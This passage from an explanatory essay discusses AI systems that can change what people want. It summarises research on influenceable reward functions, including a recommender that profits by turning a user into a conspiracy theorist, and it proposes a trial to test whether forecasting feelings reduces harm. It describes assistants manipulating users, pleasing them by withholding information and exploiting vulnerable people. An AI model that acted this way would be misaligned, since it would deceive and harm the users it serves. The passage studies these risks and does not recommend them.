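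Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the more general problem of what a machine should aim for when it can change what people want. In one of their examples, a recommendation system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently values being shown conspiracy theories at −100 each time, but once converted he would value it at 100. Over ten rounds, a system that adds up his reactions gets −100 + 9 × 100, or 800, by converting him and 0 by doing nothing. Asking Bob afterwards will not reveal a problem, because he is sincerely pleased once converted. Hindsight feedback would fail in the same way if the simulated person's values changed before they gave the rating.

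A system could instead judge its actions by what the person wanted at the start. This protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he starts out believing them, the system will keep showing them to him. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot that worked this way might encourage a patient's unhealthy ways of thinking because he approved of them when treatment began, even if he would later have questioned them.

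Designers could also limit how far ahead a machine plans, so that it gains less from slowly changing people. But a shorter horizon can create other incentives to influence them, and a system that looks only one sentence ahead has Herbie's problem. Or designers could reward influence only when it is clearly desirable from every point of view the person might come to hold. A robot that followed this rule strictly might never suggest a bereavement group to the widow, because she might come to resent the suggestion.

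Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious, sometimes so cautious that the only acceptable choice was to do nothing. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem. For example, a friend who persuades the widow to join the group changes her too, but few people would object if the friend was open about it and let her refuse.

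### Where foresight helps

A machine that already gives some weight to people's feelings can do much less harm if it can also predict them. The coat robot could have had a large *w* and still thrown out the coat, because it predicted no distress. Street describes other benefits of theory of mind. Someone who asks for help with a tax return may want to find an adviser, fill in the form or learn how taxes work, and an assistant that can tell which of these they want will waste less of their time. It could explain a diagnosis in simpler words to a confused patient, or advise someone not to hold a grudge against a friend who accidentally left them off a guest list. It might also refuse a request if it recognised that the user meant to hurt somebody.

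An assistant could help groups in a similar way. Street imagines one that advises a co-writer to soften a comment because of how the others will take it. This could prevent a quarrel that none of them wanted, but the same ability would let an assistant help one writer get his way at the others' expense. Researchers have found that, among children, ringleader bullies are better at theory of mind than their followers, their victims and the children who defend the victims. In simulated negotiations, agents that reason through more levels of what each side thinks the other is thinking tend to win.

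Most of these benefits are predicted from research on people and have not been measured in machines. Street also points out that a more accurate model of the user makes misunderstandings rarer but manipulation easier. Better theory of mind is therefore most likely to help when the machine's goal matches the user's, such as finding the right tax form. When the machine gains from the user's approval, purchases or continued attention, it may use the same skill against the user.

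### A test of whether foresight reduces harm

Few of the studies above test whether people are better off when a machine uses forecasts of their feelings. The study proposed earlier would measure accuracy, so the forecasts could not determine what the machine did. Testing the benefit requires a randomised trial in which the forecasts affect the machine's choices for some people and not for others.

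An experiment could compare four groups of people, each with a different assistant. The first assistant would use forecasts of how its actions would make the people they affect feel, and the second would work without forecasts. The third would receive forecasts made for somebody else. Any forecast of distress might make an assistant more careful, so comparing the first and third groups would show how much of the benefit came from predicting the right person's feelings. The fourth assistant could follow a simple rule, such as asking before it deletes anything. If it did as well as the first, the forecasts would not justify collecting the private information they require.

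The researchers would have to measure more than satisfaction. As in the earlier forecasting study, everyone affected would report their feelings soon afterwards and again later. The researchers would then tell them what the assistant had done and why, including any information it had withheld. If people approved of the assistant's conduct before this explanation but not afterwards, it had probably pleased them by withholding information. The explanation would not reveal every change in a person's values, so participants should also record at the start which kinds of influence they would accept.

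The trial would need to be large. If forecasts cut the share of actions that upset someone from 2% to 1%, researchers would need about 2,300 independent actions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need far more to detect harm to a small minority. If 2% of users were as easy to exploit as those in the simulated conversations about drugs, a group of 1,000 would contain only about 20 of them, and an assistant could treat them badly but still treat users better on average. The researchers would therefore have to recruit more people who are lonely, recently bereaved or heavily reliant on chatbots, watch them closely, and stop the trial if the assistant began to exploit them.
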